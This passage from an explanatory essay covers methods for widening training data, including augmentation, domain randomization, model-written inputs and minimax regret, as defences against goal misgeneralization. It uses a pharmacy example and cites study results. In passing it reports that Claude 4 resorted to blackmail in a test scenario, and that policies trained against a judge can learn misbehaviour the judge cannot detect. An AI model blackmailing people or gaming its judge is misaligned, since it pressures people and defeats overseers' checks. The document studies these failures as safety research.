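Uncertainty estimates could make the choice of set less arbitrary. Sahu and Wells describe a 2024 method, AdvPO, that estimates uncertainty from a reward model's last layer and then trains the policy for the worst case given that uncertainty. The set is then larger where the reward model had less training data. AdvPO combines DRO with the kind of estimate that DRO was supposed to replace, so it misses the same cases the estimate misses, such as a new drug that the reward model represents just like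 an old one. The only dependable way to cover the new drug is to include questions about it in the training data.

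## Widening the range of training inputs

A developer can add questions about a new drug to the training data without waiting for users to ask them, by altering existing questions, varying a simulated environment, or having a language model write new ones. These methods don't require an estimate of the model's uncertainty, but each has other requirements.

| Method | What it adds | What the developer needs |
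|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Altered copies of existing examples | Knowledge of which changes leave the right answer the same |
| Randomized environments | Random variations of a simulated task | A simulator whose range includes real conditions |
| Model-written inputs | New questions | A judge that recognizes bad answers to them |
| Minimax regret | Situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result | An estimate of the best achievable result |

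### Changes that should not matter

Data augmentation makes altered copies of labeled examples and keeps the labels. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol "my husband" can take, and a pharmacist approves an answer giving the usual adult dose. The developer can misspell the drug's name, reword the question or translate it, and keep the approval, because these changes don't affect the dose, but changing "my husband" to "my daughter" may well affect it, since the daughter could be a child. A developer who overlooked this would add wrong labels, and the model would learn to ignore the patient's age.

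*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies the same idea to jailbreaks and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. The model learns to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own opinion, as it would without the cue, so nobody has to write the target responses separately. Training for consistent outputs defended better against jailbreaks than training for consistent internal activations, but training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Both methods require the designer to know which cues are irrelevant.

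*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) explains that augmentation changes only what the model observes, while domain randomization can change the simulated environment itself. For an agent that orders repeat prescriptions, augmentation might reword the pharmacy's web page, and randomization might change which drugs are in stock.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. With enough variety in the simulator, the real world can look to the detector like one more variation. But the simulator's range has to include real conditions, and *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how engineers build and calibrate a close model of the real system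 before they randomize anything. The medicines developer could do this for a pharmacy's stock, but hardly for everything users might ask.

### Questions written by a language model

A language model can write questions that rule-based edits to existing questions would not produce. For example, a developer can ask it for questions about a new drug, have the policy answer them, and train the policy on the questions whose answers a judge rejects.

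Suppose the language model writes 10,000 questions and the policy answers 100 of them badly. If the judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, it will flag 90 bad answers and 198 good ones. The pharmacists could review these 288 in just over half a day. But if the judge detects only 10% of errors involving dangerous drug interactions, the other 90% will never reach the training data, however many questions the language model writes, and the policy may even earn reward for them.

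Training against a judge can also teach the policy to behave badly in ways the judge can't detect, so Shah and colleagues recommend checking the trained policy with a different technique.

Adversarial search goes further by optimizing inputs to make the policy fail. It is an open question whether repeating this makes the policy robust in general or only fixes the kinds of failure that are easy to find.

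### Three ways to choose a policy

A bad answer is most useful for training if a better one was possible. Regret measures how much better:

regret = best achievable reward in a situation − the policy's reward in that situation

Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret across all situations is smallest. During training, a generator produces situations where the current policy's regret is high, and the policy learns from them.

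Suppose three policies answer questions about doses. Policy A always gives the adult dose. Policy B asks for the patient's age first, which slightly annoys adults. Policy C refers everyone to a pharmacist. A few users ask about an unlabeled pill that nobody could identify from the description. The scores run from 0 to 10.

| | Adult (95% of questions) | Child (4%) | Unidentifiable pill (1%) | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
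|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 0 | **9.50** | 0 | 8 |
| Policy B | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8.87 | 0 | **2** |
| Policy C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.99 | **2** | 7 |
| Best achievable | 10 | 8 | 2 | | | |

Maximizing average reward selects policy A, because questions about children are too rare to affect the average much. Maximizing worst-case reward, as DRO would, selects policy C, because it is the only policy that gets any reward on the unidentifiable pill. Minimizing maximum regret selects policy B.

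A generator rewarded for low scores would keep producing questions about unidentifiable pills, since no policy can score above 2 on them. If it were rewarded for regret instead, it would stop once the policy had learned to refer those users to a pharmacist. It would also give policy A many questions about children, because policy A's regret on them is 8.

### Mazes that are hard but solvable

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced minimax regret as a way to generate training environments. They prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that successes and failures have clearly separate rewards. Maximizing average reward does not guarantee this. In their example, one policy scores 75, which counts as a success, in all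 five situations. Five other policies each average 80, but they do so by scoring 100 in four situations and failing the fifth with a score of 0.

Their main experiments used mazes. Nobody had computed the best achievable score in each new maze, so they trained a second agent and used its score instead:

1. The generator places the walls, the goal and the starting point.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
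3. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score.
4. The generator and the second agent receive this amount as their reward, and the first agent loses the same amount.

If walls block the way to the goal, both agents score zero and the generator gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, so the mazes get harder as the first agent improves.

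Dennis and colleagues then tested the first agent on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, it reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a generator that minimized their score and 0% for agents trained with randomly placed walls. In another maze, it reached the goal in 18% of trials, compared with 0% for both other groups. Random walls seldom form anything like a maze, so random training gave the agents little relevant practice.

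### Preventing goal misgeneralization

Those tests measured skill, but an agent can also keep its skills in a new situation and use them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as *goal misgeneralization*. If a simulated mouse nearly always finds cheese in the top left corner of a maze, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn almost the same reward in training. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can show which goal the mouse has learned.

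Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove two results. Let α be the share of revealing mazes in training, and suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that training gets within ε of the best possible value of its objective. If training maximizes average reward and α ≤ ε, the policy may go to the corner every time, because doing so lowers its average reward by at most α. For example, if revealing mazes make up 0.5% of training, training that gets within 0.01 of the best average reward may not correct the mistake. If training instead minimizes the largest regret, the policy's average reward is at most ε below the best possible on any mixture of the mazes the generator can choose from.

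The researchers tested this on three tasks, varying the share of revealing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then evaluated the policies on revealing mazes.

| Task | Wrong goal | Share of revealing mazes that random training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than the chests require | About 10% |

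In the first task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the mazes were revealing, and some worked with fewer. The most flexible method, ACCEL, makes new mazes by randomly editing ones with high regret. When the researchers gave it the exact best achievable score, it worked in all three tasks even when only 1 in 100,000 mazes was revealing.

The generator must still be able to produce a revealing maze. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one, so ACCEL had to find a few by chance. When its edits could make that change, ACCEL sometimes prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original training mazes included no revealing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in revealing situations, which is doubtful for a language model because its reward model may have few labels for such cases.

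### Poor estimates of regret

Outside simple simulations, developers don't know the best achievable score, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it using the highest score reached in the same maze during training. This worked poorly for keys and chests, where the revealing mazes have many keys but few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high score by chance. If the best possible score is 3 but the agent always scores 1, the estimated regret is 0 when the true regret is 2, and the generator doesn't select the maze that would correct the agent. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random training on that task.

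Noise can make the regret estimate too high. Suppose half of all pharmacists accept a blunt answer, and the developer collects one verdict on each of ten similar answers. The best verdict is 1 and the average is about 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.5 even if no policy could do better. The generator would then fill the training data with divisive questions, much as selecting by total uncertainty does.

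Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, applied minimax regret to language models. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and estimated regret as the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They then sampled prompts in proportion to this gap and generated variations of them. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on Arena-Hard after one round of DPO and then a further round on different prompts.

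| Prompts in the further round | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No further round | 51.6% |
| High-regret prompts, unchanged | 55.3% |
| Variations of prompts chosen uniformly | 57.5% |
| New prompts, mostly from people | 59.8% |
| Variations of high-regret prompts | 60.1% |

Uniformly chosen variations account for 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained. Choosing by regret added the other 2.6 points, which could be chance on a benchmark of 500 prompts. The method also did better with better reward models, as one would expect, because an overrated response raises the estimate of what is achievable. If all the sampled answers to a question about a new drug are equally wrong, the estimated regret is close to zero and the method will rarely select that question.

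*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same term for the different problem of dividing training among data sources the developer already has. Its method doesn't generate situations that are missing from all of those sources.

### Holding out whole types of situation

After widening the training data, the developer needs to test whether the model can handle types of situation that nobody added. As with tests of an uncertainty estimate, the developer should hold out whole types, such as all questions about children, instead of random examples, and should choose them before generating any data. The developer can then train one model on the original data and another on the same number of examples from the widened data, and compare them on the held-out types. If widening cuts failures from 10% to 2% on random examples but only from 10% to 9% on the held-out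 types, the model has learned little beyond the types in its training data.

The held-out types should also vary in how unfamiliar they are. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar is too coarse.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a test of this kind on language model agents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of four text-based tasks (household chores, online shopping, a box-pushing puzzle and laboratory experiments) and tested it on the other three. In some runs, they added irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to half of the training attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, with the last three columns averaged over the three tasks not used for training.

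| Trained on | Gain on that task | Others, before training | Others, after | Others, after training with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chores | 60.6 points | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Shopping | 28.7 points | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Puzzle | 35.7 points | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

Testing only on random examples from the training task would have shown the large gains but missed the losses on other tasks. Adding irrelevant details to the training inputs recovered some of those losses, but none of the averages rose above its starting level. In runs from another starting model, the added details slightly lowered success on the puzzle.

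The model in the table had first learned from examples of every task except the puzzle. These examples protected its performance on the tasks they covered but seem to have made its performance on the puzzle more vulnerable. After training on shopping, its success on the puzzle fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while a model without the earlier examples stayed at about 12.5%. Widening the training data can therefore make a model worse at tasks that are still left out.

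After Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, Anthropic concluded that the main cause was similar gaps in the model's safety training, which left it to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether regret-based training stops a language model from learning the wrong goal. Ye and colleagues measured the general quality of responses, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested goals only in mazes with exact rewards. A suitable experiment would use estimated regret to generate training situations, exclude whole types of situation from training, and check which goal the model pursues in the excluded types.
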